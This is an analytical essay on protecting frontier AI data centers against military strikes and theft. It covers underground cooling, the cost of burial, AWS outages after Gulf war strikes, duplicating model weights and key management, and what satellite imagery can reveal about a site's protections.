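Since the attacks, burying data centers has become a serious proposal. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant construction for a major AI project. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports that Russia's digital ministry recommended underground, rock or bunker sites for strategically important data centers after Ukrainian drones struck Russian ones in October 2026. Enough rock stops drones and many missiles and bombs, but it carries heat away from the chips very slowly.

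Suppose the chips and other equipment at an underground site produce 1 gigawatt of heat, and fans remove it with air that leaves 15 °C warmer than it entered. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and warming a kilogram of air by 1 °C takes about 1,000 joules, so each cubic meter can carry about 18,000 joules. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so the site needs about 55,000 cubic meters of air every second.

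If the air moves at 5 meters a second, the outlets must total about 11,000 square meters, roughly one and a half soccer fields, and the intakes about the same. Faster air would allow smaller openings, but the fans would use much more power. Builders can also fit valves that close when a blast wave arrives, though keeping them closed for long would overheat the chips.

Water needs much less space. A cubic meter of water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as a cubic meter of air for the same rise in temperature. The same gigawatt would warm about 16 cubic meters of water a second by 15 °C. At 3 meters a second, that flow fits through one pipe about 2.6 meters across, with a second for the incoming water.

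| Heat to remove | Air, warmed by 15 °C | Openings for outgoing air at 5 m/s | Water, warmed by 15 °C | Water, if all the heat goes into evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 550 m³ a second | 110 m² | 0.16 m³ a second | 350 m³ a day |
| 100 megawatts | 5,500 m³ a second | 1,100 m² | 1.6 m³ a second | 3,500 m³ a day |
| 1 gigawatt | 55,000 m³ a second | 11,000 m² | 16 m³ a second | 35,000 m³ a day |

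The warm water still has to be cooled or discharged. A site beside the sea or a large river could draw in cold water and return it warmer, if regulators allowed it. It would then need little on the surface except intakes, pumps and outlets. Elsewhere, the warm water goes to chillers or cooling towers on the surface.

Evaporative cooling requires less flow but consumes the water. The Modern War Institute says some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day. Evaporating that much water removes only about half a gigawatt of heat, so a gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would need nearly twice as much.

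The rock cannot absorb the heat either. Warming a cubic meter of rock by 1 °C takes about 2.2 million joules, so a gigawatt of heat would warm nearly four million cubic meters by 10 °C every day. In practice, heat moves through stone so slowly that only the rock beside the halls would warm much.

This helps explain why people disagree about whether putting a data center underground saves money on cooling. A report by Roscongress, a Russian foundation that organizes business forums, counts such savings as an advantage, according to ПРАЙМ's *В "Росконгрессе" рассказали о спросе на альтернативные варианты размещения ЦОДов* (2026). Anton Averyanov, who heads the Russian technology group ST IT, told Коммерсантъ's *ЦОДы ищут бункер* that an underground data center becomes something like a bathhouse and would probably need more cooling capacity. Cold air, groundwater or a nearby fjord may well save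 a small site money, but a gigawatt site can't count on a mine having enough cold air or water.

### Can a frontier site go underground?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that they "cannot easily be placed underground" to escape conventional attack. Their case for MAIM depends partly on this claim, but they give no figures for it.

The calculation supports the claim that an air-cooled gigawatt site underground would need openings so large that it would lose some of the protection of burial. With water cooling, the openings are no longer the main obstacle, but the site still needs a field of heat rejection equipment on the surface unless there is a large body of water nearby.

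Existing underground data centers are also far smaller. Pionen, in a former nuclear shelter 30 meters below ground in Sweden, has a capacity of a little more than 1 megawatt, according to Коммерсантъ. A gigawatt site has nearly a thousand times that capacity. An owner also can't add blocks to a mine as easily as to a field, which is a serious drawback for AI companies because they often build their sites in stages.

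CNews' *В России спроектирован первый подземный ЦОД* (2026) reports that MeGa Plast, a construction company in Omsk, Russia, has designed a much bigger underground data center, for 4,200 racks of AI equipment. It would recover 100 megawatts of heat for the hotels, offices and water park of a 160-meter tower above it, though the tower could hardly use that much in summer.

The expected cost is also implausibly low. MeGa Plast expects to spend 15.6 billion rubles, or about 156 million rubles per megawatt if the heat recovery figure matches the computing load. An ordinary above-ground data center in Russia costs about eight times as much per megawatt. The company has finished only preliminary designs and is still looking for investors, so the project is weak evidence that 100-megawatt sites can be built underground.

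The evidence so far favors Hendrycks and Khoja on whole frontier sites. But an owner could put only the racks and storage underground and leave the chillers and generators on the surface. Although an attack on the cooling could still stop such a site, most of the chips and the stored weights would probably survive, and the owner would have to replace chillers rather than tens of thousands of AI processors. Rivals who relied on being able to destroy the site might then be able only to delay its work until it was repaired.

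### What burial costs

Estimates of the extra cost range from about a third to 100%, and several come from people with a stake in the answer. Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. A concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, not including energy, cooling or servers.

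Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting estimates that an underground data center in Russia costs 30 to 40 percent more than a comparable site above ground, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры с защитой от внешних угроз* (2026). His firm puts the average cost above ground at 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of computing load. The firm is a consultancy and doesn't sell bunkers, but it earns its income from companies that are planning data centers.

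Ilya Massukh, who directs a Russian center that promotes domestic replacements for foreign technology, gave a third estimate in НСН's *Пора закапываться*. He wants Russia to put its backup data centers underground and suggested budgeting twice as much as for a well-protected site on the surface. Using an existing mine or factory might make the work a little cheaper.

Hall and Massukh both have reason to make burial sound affordable, yet their estimates are higher than the consultancy's, so its 30 to 40 percent may be too low. Hall's estimate could also differ from Patrikeev's because Hall's covers only the shell, while Patrikeev's covers a working data center with its power and cooling.

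The shell is a small part of that total. According to ServerNews' *NF Group*, a report on the Russian market, engineering systems make up about 75 percent of the cost of building a data center and general construction about 15 percent. If burial doubled only the construction cost, the total would rise by 15 percent. To raise the total by 35 percent through construction alone, burial would have to more than triple that cost.

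The rest of the increase probably comes from equipment that a surface site doesn't need. CNews lists supports and waterproofing for the tunnels, mine ventilation, gas monitoring, underground fire suppression, evacuation systems, hoists, and power and fiber-optic lines from the surface. Costs also depend on whether the owner digs a new space or adapts an old one. The cheapest site that Hall's company had priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, well under half his figure for a new one.

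None of these estimates is for a frontier AI site. Most of Hall's customers want something smaller than a city block. Artem Semenikhin, an independent expert quoted by CNews, expects Russia's demand for underground data centers by 2031 to be five to ten sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each, or at most 0.1 gigawatts in total. Multiplying the price of a small bunker by a hundred would not give a reliable price for a large one, because a larger cavern may need a different kind of rock and a different cooling system.

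The added cost may matter less to an AI company than these percentages suggest, because construction estimates usually leave out the chips. If chips and other computing equipment made up two-thirds of the total cost, a 35 percent increase in everything else would raise the total by only about 12 percent.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. Hall estimates that an underground facility takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Massukh expects two to three years, mostly by adapting existing spaces. Both estimates imply a shorter delay than the three- to fivefold increase in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they are for much smaller sites. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so an extra year or two of construction could cost a company more than the concrete.

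Finding a location is also hard. Yevgeny Virtser, head of a Russian engineering company, told CNews that the ground has to be stable and that the owner has to bring in power and communications. Nikita Tsaplin, head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS, warned in Kommersant that cables and pipes usually enter an underground site through one shaft, so damage to the shaft can cut off everything below. His company may not be neutral because it sells hosting, but builders have to deal with the problem either way. They can dig a second shaft some distance away, at extra cost.

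### Copies elsewhere

The experience of Amazon's customers supports a different kind of protection, which is to spread computing across separate sites. AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that data can pass between them quickly. If a fire or power failure stops one zone, the others are supposed to take over.

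Relying on several zones for recovery works well when failures are independent. If each of two zones has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given month, the chance that both fail in the same month is 1 in 10,000. War makes failures much less independent, because whoever attacks one zone may attack its neighbor on the same day. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and standard recovery plans that relied on several zones failed.

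404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that AWS advised customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe." In Bahrain, where the March strike had affected one zone, most customers moved their work elsewhere over the following weeks. In April a second zone failed, and the whole region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain data center.

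On September 15, AWS announced that some of the data was permanently lost. In Bahrain, it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in this Region," according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS said the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand. In the UAE, AWS permanently lost only the data that customers kept only in one of the three zones, and it continued work on the other two.

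Most customers in both countries had already resumed operations in other regions by then. Some restored backups, and others copied data that was still accessible. Customers who had kept all their data in Bahrain and had not moved it before April had nothing to restore. AWS makes customers responsible for their own remote backups, so one company could recover its data while another that rented identical servers in the same building could lose everything.

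Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech who specializes in data security, told Jones that storing copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. Copies within one region cost less to transfer, but he recommends paying more to keep them farther apart. The Roscongress report also favors spreading computing capacity over a wide area, with active defenses and backup power, rather than relying on any single kind of protected site.

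An AI company can protect its model weights in the same way. During a long training run, it can also save the unfinished model at regular intervals and send each version to a distant site. If an attack destroys the first site, the company loses only the training done since the last copy. But each copy needs its own theft protection, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy.

Duplicating the computing power is much more expensive. Amazon's customers could resume work elsewhere because other regions had servers for them. A company in the middle of a frontier training run would need another huge cluster of AI chips, either idle or doing work it could interrupt. Without one, the company would still have the model but might have to wait months for enough machines to continue training it.

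Operators could also move the surviving chips. According to UA.News, Yandex says that the Ukrainian attacks did not damage its three supercomputers and that it has since moved them to new sites. This is the company's own account, and it has reason to reassure its customers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that these machines run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily replace, so saving the chips would have been worth much more to Yandex than saving the buildings.

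## Features that serve both purposes

Most of the features an outsider can see at a data center help somewhat against both theft and strikes, and many owners would pay for them even if they feared neither. By contrast, keeping a second copy of a model in another region helps its owner survive a strike but gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

### Walls, roofs and barriers

A windowless concrete wall delays an intruder and stops bomb fragments. It also resists fire, and it is a cheap way to enclose a very large room because builders can cast the panels flat on the ground and tilt them upright. Many warehouses have such walls for their low cost and fire resistance, often under a light steel roof that would hardly slow a drone.

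A wall is better evidence of strike protection when it surrounds equipment that holds no secrets. A thief who wants model weights gains nothing from a chiller or an electrical transformer, so a thick wall around one is probably there to protect it from explosions, fire or vandals. A thin wall may only be there to reduce noise.

A room can also be secure against thieves without being strong. ODNI's specifications for government secure rooms suggest walls of studs, wallboard and plywood. An intruder could not get through such a wall without making noise and leaving marks, but a bomb would destroy it. Likewise, the ceiling that closes off a Red Zone (the sealed area in the SL5 draft) does not have to be strong enough to count as overhead cover.

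Where hurricanes or tornadoes are common, owners buy strong roofs to keep wind and rain off the servers. Engineers fasten these roofs down because a storm mostly pulls them upward. An explosion above pushes a roof in, so resisting it takes a thicker slab and heavier columns. Blast pressure can also be much higher than wind pressure. A 200-mile-an-hour wind exerts about 0.7 psi, and perhaps two or three times that at the edges of a roof. The 227-kilogram bomb in the government manual puts 80 psi on a wall 15 meters away, though only for thousandths of a second.

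A storm-rated roof is poor evidence of strike protection in Oklahoma, where tornadoes are reason enough to build one. A thick concrete roof in a place with mild weather is better evidence, unless it was built to support chillers.

The location of vehicle barriers helps show what they are for. Bollards right outside a loading door stop thieves from ramming it and careless drivers from hitting it, but a truck bomb can still get within a few meters of the hall. Barriers along the site boundary keep a truck bomb farther away. If they also keep trucks away from the transformers and chillers, the owner is probably worried about more than theft.

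### Remote sites, buried sites and anti-drone equipment

A remote location can help protect a data center from both theft and strikes. Strangers stand out there, and the owner has room for a wide perimeter, though the police may be an hour away. An attack would endanger fewer civilians, and the site may be out of range of some weapons. But remote areas also have cheap land and power, so an observer should ask what the site is remote from. Access to gas is enough to explain a data center beside a pipeline in an empty district. Strike protection is a more likely motive if the owner gave up cheap power to move away from a hostile border.

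Russian companies faced this choice before Ukraine began striking data centers. In August 2023, after drones had hit office towers in Moscow, Kommersant reported that large companies were moving their data beyond the Urals, and gave the growing danger of attack in the capital as one reason. Demand at cloud providers in Yekaterinburg and Novosibirsk was 20 to 30 percent higher than a year earlier. The companies could rent space in existing data centers, so the buildings would not have shown why they moved.

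Burial leaves a thief only a few ways in, and soil and rock weaken stray signals from the equipment. Placing the hall 50 meters down instead of 5 adds little protection against theft, but the extra rock can stop a bomb from reaching it, so depth is better evidence of strike protection than burial itself. An owner may also build underground because land is scarce or an old mine is for sale. However, Jones notes that burial complicates maintenance, which is a serious drawback for a company that replaces its chips every few years.

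Anti-drone equipment can protect against spying as well as bombing. A small drone can film the guards' routine or carry a radio receiver to the roof, and some owners don't want hobbyists overhead. Radar, microphones and cameras that detect drones are useful in all these cases, because guards can then look for the pilot. Nets are hardly any use against a camera, which can film from outside them, so an owner who hangs nets over chillers expects something to hit the chillers.

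### Shielding against leaks and pulses

A shielded room can both keep computers' stray signals from leaking out and protect the equipment inside from an electromagnetic pulse. Such a pulse is a burst of radio energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion or a smaller special-purpose weapon. It causes surges in wires that can destroy electronics.

A closed metal shell weakens radio waves in both directions, so the same room can serve both purposes. ETS-Lindgren (2026), a shielding manufacturer, advertises a rack enclosure that weakens signals by at least 80 decibels, a factor of 100 million in power. In a brochure, the company also offers shielded equipment enclosures that meet both the American military standard for pulse protection and NSA 94-106, the specification that Thiergart and colleagues want for racks with the most sensitive weights.

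Protection against leaks and protection against pulses differ mostly at the openings in the shell. Power cables, data lines and coolant pipes have to pass through it, and a cable can carry a faint signal out or a large surge in. A filter against leaks blocks the signal, while a filter against pulses has to withstand the surge and, according to the WBDG, a guide to building design, keep it from reaching sensitive equipment. ETS-Lindgren's rack enclosure comes with pulse-rated filters, and customers also worried about eavesdropping can get specially designed power and data filters. An order for the filters would therefore be better evidence of the owner's purpose than an order for the shell.

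Another difference is how much of the site the owner shields. Eavesdropping is a danger only where equipment handles secrets. A pulse can also damage the electronics that control pumps, chillers and generators, so a site that must keep running needs to protect those too. CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, describes four levels of protection in its *EMP Protection Guidelines* (2019), the cheapest of which allows longer outages. Shielding the server room but not the cooling controls might save the chips, but the work in progress could still be lost when cooling fails.

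The owner usually has to decide on shielding early, because it typically achieves 100 decibels or more in a new building but only about 60 when added later. Shielding added later therefore lets through about ten thousand times as much power. Owners also shield rooms for ordinary reasons, such as a powerful radio transmitter nearby or a customer contract that requires it.

### Why spare equipment is normal

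Spare chillers and generators would help after an attack, but most data centers have some. The best-known scale for this equipment comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* reports more than 4,000 awards in over 122 countries. The table applies the scale's four tiers to an invented site that needs ten chillers to stay cool.

| Tier | Equipment | What can still interrupt the site |
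|---|---|---|
| I | Ten chillers, one route for power | Maintenance or any failure |
| II | Eleven chillers, one route for power | Some maintenance, a failure in the route |
| III | Eleven chillers, a second route in reserve | An unexpected failure or an operator's mistake |
| IV | Enough chillers that ten still run after any one fails; two routes in use at once | Several failures at once |

Most data centers are at Tier III, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Matt Stansberry of the Uptime Institute told the publication that maintenance has to happen often, and that Tier III lets staff switch equipment off before they work on it. Working on live electrical equipment is dangerous, so the most common reason for a second power route is safe maintenance rather than protection from thieves or attackers.

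Uptime Institute (2021) advises owners to choose a tier according to the business value of the work, noting that Tier IV is not always better than Tier II. An AI training run can stop and resume from its last saved version, while a bank's payment system can't pause without trouble, so a site used only for training may need less spare equipment than a bank. If it has more, the owner may plan to serve customers from it later, or may want it to survive an attack.

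Redundancy helps a little against theft, because backup power keeps cameras and electronic locks working if an intruder cuts the supply. But more machines mean more visits from outside technicians, whom the guards have to escort.

The tiers concern single failures, so a bomb that destroys two of the eleven chillers leaves the invented site one short. Tier IV comes closest to protecting against a strike because it alone requires compartments, according to a Siemens summary. These keep one accident from spreading to both power routes, but the risk of ordinary fire is enough to explain them. An observer learns more from seeing spare machines in widely separated groups, each with its own wall or cover, than from counting them.

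### Why cloud companies duplicate their sites

Cloud companies also spread their customers' work over several data centers, which in effect keeps whole data centers in reserve. AWS has 123 availability zones in 39 regions, according to TechChannel. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that zones don't share generators or cooling equipment. Its list of dangers that should not affect two zones at once includes power cuts, water disruption, severed fiber-optic lines, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not attacks.

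The maximum distance of about 100 kilometers also has a technical reason. Many customers want every change to their data saved in two zones before the system confirms it. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back. Data Center Dynamics reported that Peter DeSantis, then in charge of AWS's infrastructure, gave the same round-trip time as the company's target. He said greater distance always reduces risk, but with diminishing returns after a handful of miles.

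He is surely right about a tornado or a burst water main. But a drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers the whole 100 kilometers in about half an hour, so the same attacker can reach neighboring zones, as in the Gulf.

The Russian digital ministry gave similar advice in 2023, recommending that state bodies keep backups in separate data centers, even within a single city, according to Kommersant. Alexei Raevsky, who heads the security company Zecurion, expected them to use existing data centers, where the backup servers would stay in standby until the main site failed. A government could thus make an important system much harder to knock out, while outsiders would see no new building or other change in satellite images and hardly any extra power use.

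### Four tests

Almost any of these features can have an innocent reason, so an observer needs to look at how the owner has arranged them. Thieves and missiles take different routes to different targets, which suggests four tests.

An observer can begin by comparing the protection at the sides with that overhead. A thief comes along the ground, usually wants to use a door, and has to get out again, while a drone, missile or bomb comes from above. Thick walls and guarded doors under a light roof are therefore evidence that the designers were concerned about intruders, and overhead nets and heavy roof slabs are evidence that they were concerned about weapons. The exception is truck bombs, which strong walls and distant barriers also protect against.

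An owner who spends heavily on the data hall that holds the weights but leaves the chillers behind a wire fence is probably more worried about theft than about a strike. Covers, walls and buried lines for the chillers and transformers make more sense as strike protection. A better fence around them is weaker evidence, because transformers also attract copper thieves and saboteurs on foot.

Duplicate sites are evidence of strike protection only if they are far enough apart that one attack is unlikely to reach both, and the duplicate can take over. The distance needed depends on the potential attacker's weapons. Bahrain is only about 50 kilometers long, so no two sites in the country are far apart for an enemy with cruise missiles. To take over, the duplicate needs enough chips, enough power and a recent copy of the data, not just an archive of the weights.

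The remaining test is whether the owner keeps valuable things in a few places or spreads them out. Concentrating them makes theft harder because the owner can put the best guards and most trusted staff there, but it also means one successful strike can destroy everything. The test works for weights but not for know-how, which RAND notes is much harder to keep in one place.

### One copy or many

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, while an attacker who wants to wipe out the model has to destroy them all. Suppose there are *n* copies, each at its own site, and that in a given year each has a chance *t* of being stolen and a chance *d* of being destroyed. If the sites' fates are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − (1 − t)^n, and the chance that the owner loses every copy is d^n. With an invented 2 percent for theft and 20 percent for destruction, the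 results are:

| Copies | Chance that a thief gets the weights | Chance that the owner loses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |

A second copy adds 2 percentage points to the risk of theft but cuts the risk of loss by 16 points. The fourth and fifth copies together add nearly 4 points to the risk of theft and cut the risk of loss by less than 1 point. An owner concerned about both risks might stop at two or three copies.

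In a war, site losses are rarely independent, so extra copies may protect less than the table suggests. Thefts may not be independent either. One corrupt administrator may already have access to every copy, in which case another copy adds little risk.

From SL3 upward, RAND's security levels require a company to keep its model weights in a small number of centrally managed places and to have several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy.

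During training, developers repeatedly save versions of the model, called checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and found that existing security standards don't cover checkpoints adequately. It wants companies to protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most sensitive systems.

Encryption reduces the conflict between survival and secrecy. An encrypted archive is useless to a thief without the key, so the owner can keep several archives at less risk. But the key then has to survive too. At SL5, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover a lost key. If a missile destroys the site that holds the only key, the archives elsewhere can't be read. The owner could split the key into five parts, stored in five places, so that any three can rebuild it. The key would then survive the loss of any two parts, and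 a thief would have to steal three to use it.

Encryption gives less protection to a backup site that can take over at once than to an archive. The backup site's chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the site needs almost the same guards, vetted staff and sealed rooms as the original. This makes it far more expensive than an archive for an owner who also wants strong theft protection.

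The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes duplication harder still. It allows a company to have protected sites in several places, but requires any transfer of weights too big for the cap on outgoing data to travel on encrypted drives. They concede that this may rule out training one model across distant sites. One speculative alternative is to carry updates between the sites once a day. A duplicate that received checkpoints by daily courier would be roughly a day behind when a strike came.

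Two projects on designing secure sites from scratch went further in the same direction. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, designed a site to resist state-backed attackers and removed every process and feature they thought unnecessary. They settled on fixed software, no networking and few people on site, and accepted that the system would be available only intermittently. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, with limited connections and restricted access. RAND argues that companies could build them now with proven technology, a more hopeful view of SL5 than it took in 2024.

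RAND recommends these sites for uses such as national security and emergency response. People in these fields might need the model most during a war, when a site with few connections and few staff would be hardest to repair or replace. An owner who wants both secrecy and survival can build several such sites, but each will cost about as much to guard as the first.

### Trying the tests on three invented sites

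A data center could have thick walls, a shielded server room and a single guarded entrance, but also a light steel roof and chillers that stand in the open behind a wire fence. One drone could shut it down by hitting the chillers. If the company also has no other site, all four tests indicate theft protection.

The tests correctly identify what the vault's protection does, but they could still mislead an observer about what its owner fears. The owner may fear strikes but rely on the country's air defenses, or plan to add protection in a later stage of construction. The missing nets and walls are stronger evidence than the exposed chillers, because chillers have to stand in the open anyway, but the owner could have added nets and walls without blocking the airflow.

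An owner might have three sheds in regions a thousand kilometers apart, each with a thin fence, a light roof and ordinary spare equipment. The roofs and cooling yards show no special protection, but the last two tests favor strike protection because the sites are far apart and the owner has spread its assets. An ordinary cloud company would build this way to be near its customers and to buy power where it could. The tests can help separate strike protection from theft protection, but these commercial reasons are a more likely explanation here than either.

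The observer would also have to know whether the sheds can run each other's workloads. If each normally uses two-thirds of its capacity, the other two have just enough spare capacity to take over when one is lost. If each uses 90 percent, they can take on less than a quarter of the lost work. The buildings look the same in both cases. The thin fence also doesn't prove that theft protection is weak.

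The mountain site is harder to classify. Its halls are deep in the rock behind one guarded portal, and the company has no duplicate. The rock protects against bombs, but the single portal and the lack of copies suit an owner worried about thieves. The owner may have wanted both kinds of protection, and the mountain provides a good deal of each, so this mix of features doesn't make the purpose unclear.

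Cooling would be the most useful feature to check. If rows of chillers stand outside the tunnel entrance, the rock protects only the chips and weights. If the generators are inside and the site draws cold water from a lake through separate tunnels, the owner has paid to keep it running under attack. A second entrance some distance away would also suggest strike protection, because it makes one bomb less likely to close the site but gives thieves another way in. However, fire rules may require a second exit anyway. If the company bought an old mine cheaply, the rock and the single entrance may have come with it.

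An owner who knows the tests can also defeat them. A company could leave its main site with a light roof and open chillers, and rent standby servers in another firm's data center under a contract that no outsider sees. The roof and cooling tests would then suggest that the owner was unconcerned about strikes, even though the standby servers were its most important protection against them.

### The features compared

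The last column gives the detail that does most to separate the two purposes for each feature.

| Feature | Value against theft | Value against strikes | Ordinary reason | Discriminating detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowless concrete walls | Moderate: few ways in | Moderate: stop fragments from the side | Cheap, fire-resistant; servers need no daylight | Whether thick walls also surround chillers and transformers |
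| Storm-rated roof | Low | Low: may stop the smallest drones | Wind, rain, insurance | Whether the roof is fastened against uplift or built to bear a blast from above |
| Vehicle barriers | Moderate: stop ramming and getaway vehicles | High against truck bombs, none against aircraft or missiles | Traffic accidents | Whether they stand at the doors or far from the buildings |
| Burial | High: few entrances | High for the halls, low for equipment on the surface | Scarce land, a cheap old mine | Depth, number of portals, protection for cooling |
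| Shielded rooms | High against eavesdropping | High against pulses, none against explosions | Nearby transmitters, customers' contracts | Type of filter; whether cooling and power controls are shielded too |
| Spare cooling and power | Low: keeps alarms and locks working | Moderate: covers limited damage | Maintenance and breakdowns | Whether the spares are in separate, protected groups |
| Duplicated sites | Negative: another target | High if they can take over | Outages, customers in several places | Distance, spare computing capacity, age of the latest copy |
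| Remote siting | Moderate: strangers stand out | Moderate: may be out of range | Cheap land and power | Whether the owner gave up cheaper power to move away from a threat |
| Anti-drone equipment | Moderate against spying | Moderate to high, depending on the drone | Privacy, hobbyists | Whether it only detects drones or also stops them |

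## What satellites can show

Walls around chillers, the depth of a hall and the weight of a roof all help distinguish strike protection from theft protection, and all are large enough to show up in satellite images. Whether an outsider sees them depends on the sensor and, even more, on when the satellite passes over.

### Three kinds of sensor

An optical satellite photographs the ground in reflected sunlight, so it cannot do so in darkness or through clouds or thick smoke. Its resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two large sites, treats anything better than one meter as high resolution. At 50 centimeters, an analyst can usually identify the main halls, substations, generators and cooling towers of a large data center. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller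 are distinct only at about 30 centimeters or better, which is close to the finest resolution that companies sell.

A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through clouds. Its images take practice to read because metal edges and corners look bright while smooth pavement looks black. Analysts can also compare echoes from repeated passes to detect whether the ground has sunk by a centimeter or less. The Federation of American Scientists left radar to future research, and there has been much less public testing of radar than of optical images for studying data centers.

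Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, by day or night but not through clouds. Most thermal imagery used to be coarse. Images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of around 100 meters, according to SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space*. SatVu, a London company, offers 3.5 meters. A hall 100 meters square fills about one Landsat pixel and about 800 SatVu pixels.

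| Sensor | Sharpest resolution | How often it can view a site | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Europe's Sentinel-2) | 10 m | About every five days | Clouds, darkness |
| Commercial optical | About 30 cm | Daily, sometimes several times a day | Clouds, darkness |
| Commercial radar | About 25 cm | Daily, sometimes several times a day | Metal and concrete |
| Free thermal (Landsat) | About 100 m | About every eight days | Clouds |
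| Commercial thermal (SatVu) | 3.5 m | Daily | Clouds |

SatVu's figures are the least proven. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which chillers and transformers were running. But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the image came from the company's first satellite, whose camera had since failed. A replacement launched in March 2026, and UP42's *SatVu*, a sales page for the company's images, advertises daily coverage anywhere in the world.

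The middle column shows how often a satellite could photograph a site. Usually it does so only if someone orders the image, and a recent high-resolution one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a large Chinese AI data center, relies on seven high-resolution images to cover almost three years of construction.

### Reading a finished site

Fence wire is far too thin for any of these sensors to resolve, but the fence line is visible because posts cast shadows, crews clear a strip on either side, and guards wear a track along it. Gates are where the roads narrow and trucks wait. An analyst can count the rings of fencing and the entrances, but can see little else of a finished site's theft protection from above.

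Standoff is the easiest protection to measure. In an image at 30 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can locate a fence 50 meters from a hall to within about a meter. An error of that size hardly changes the estimated pressure that a truck bomb at the fence would put on the hall's wall. The image doesn't show how large a bomb the owner planned for.

The analyst can also measure height from shadows. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 4-meter wall around a transformer casts a 4-meter shadow, about 13 pixels long, which is enough to tell whether the wall is taller than the equipment behind it. Thickness is harder to measure because a 30-centimeter wall is one pixel wide and a 60-centimeter wall is two, and both blur into the ground beside them, so a noise screen and a light blast wall may look alike.

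The openings in anti-drone netting are much smaller than a pixel, so an optical image shows the netting only indirectly, through the frame that holds it up, the shadows of the posts, and equipment below that looks dimmer than in older images. Plastic netting is nearly transparent to radar, so radar can still detect the machinery underneath, but a fine metal mesh reflects the pulses and hides the machinery.

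Satellite photos of a data center's roof reveal little about whether it could withstand a strike. These roofs are usually flat, with a pale surface to reflect sunlight, and a white waterproof membrane looks the same over thin steel as over a meter of concrete. A thick slab warms and cools more slowly than a thin one, so thermal images taken at noon and before dawn might in principle tell them apart, but the insulation just below the membrane would probably hide most of the difference.

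Air-defense positions are often recognizable from their launchers, radar vehicles and earth banks. Some air-defense radars leave bright stripes across images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which use the same frequency band. But mobile launchers can leave within hours, so a single image can easily miss them. A battery next to a data center may be there to protect an airport or a power station.

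### Before the roof closes

Timing matters because builders cover their work as they go. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of a typical project as site clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. The thickness of the walls, the floor slab and the footings under the columns are open to the sky only from the foundation stage to the roofing stage. Footings are especially useful because a heavy roof needs larger or more numerous ones, and a concrete pad two or three meters across is easy to see, unlike the column it supports. The federation's study suggests that analysts could also estimate the number of rack rows from the unfinished floor.

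Its example is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the UAE. An image from October 14, 2024, shows the first disturbed ground, a day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows bare soil where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. By mid-November 2025, the roof had made significant progress.

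Anyone who wanted to see into the Ajman building had about thirteen months. Even a careful study can miss things in that time. The study's published images have a gap from mid-November 2024 to early April 2025, so they would not show a power-cable trench that a crew dug and refilled in January.

The gap at the Huawei site was longer. Epoch AI's timeline jumps from the start of land clearing in October 2023 to an image from February 2025 that shows the first building structurally complete. Seeing what is under its roof would require another image from those sixteen months. Free images with 10-meter pixels would not show how thick a wall is.

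The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt (2026). The very largest often take less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To capture the foundations and the frame, an observer therefore has to identify a site early and order images every few weeks. At a few thousand dollars per image, a picture every two weeks for a year costs less than $100,000 per site, which a government can easily afford but most researchers with dozens of sites to watch cannot.

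Satellites can't see most theft protection being installed, because builders usually put in interior partitions, vestibules, shielded rooms and alarms after the roof and outer walls have made the building weatherproof. Even daily satellite images throughout construction would probably not show them.

### Following the soil

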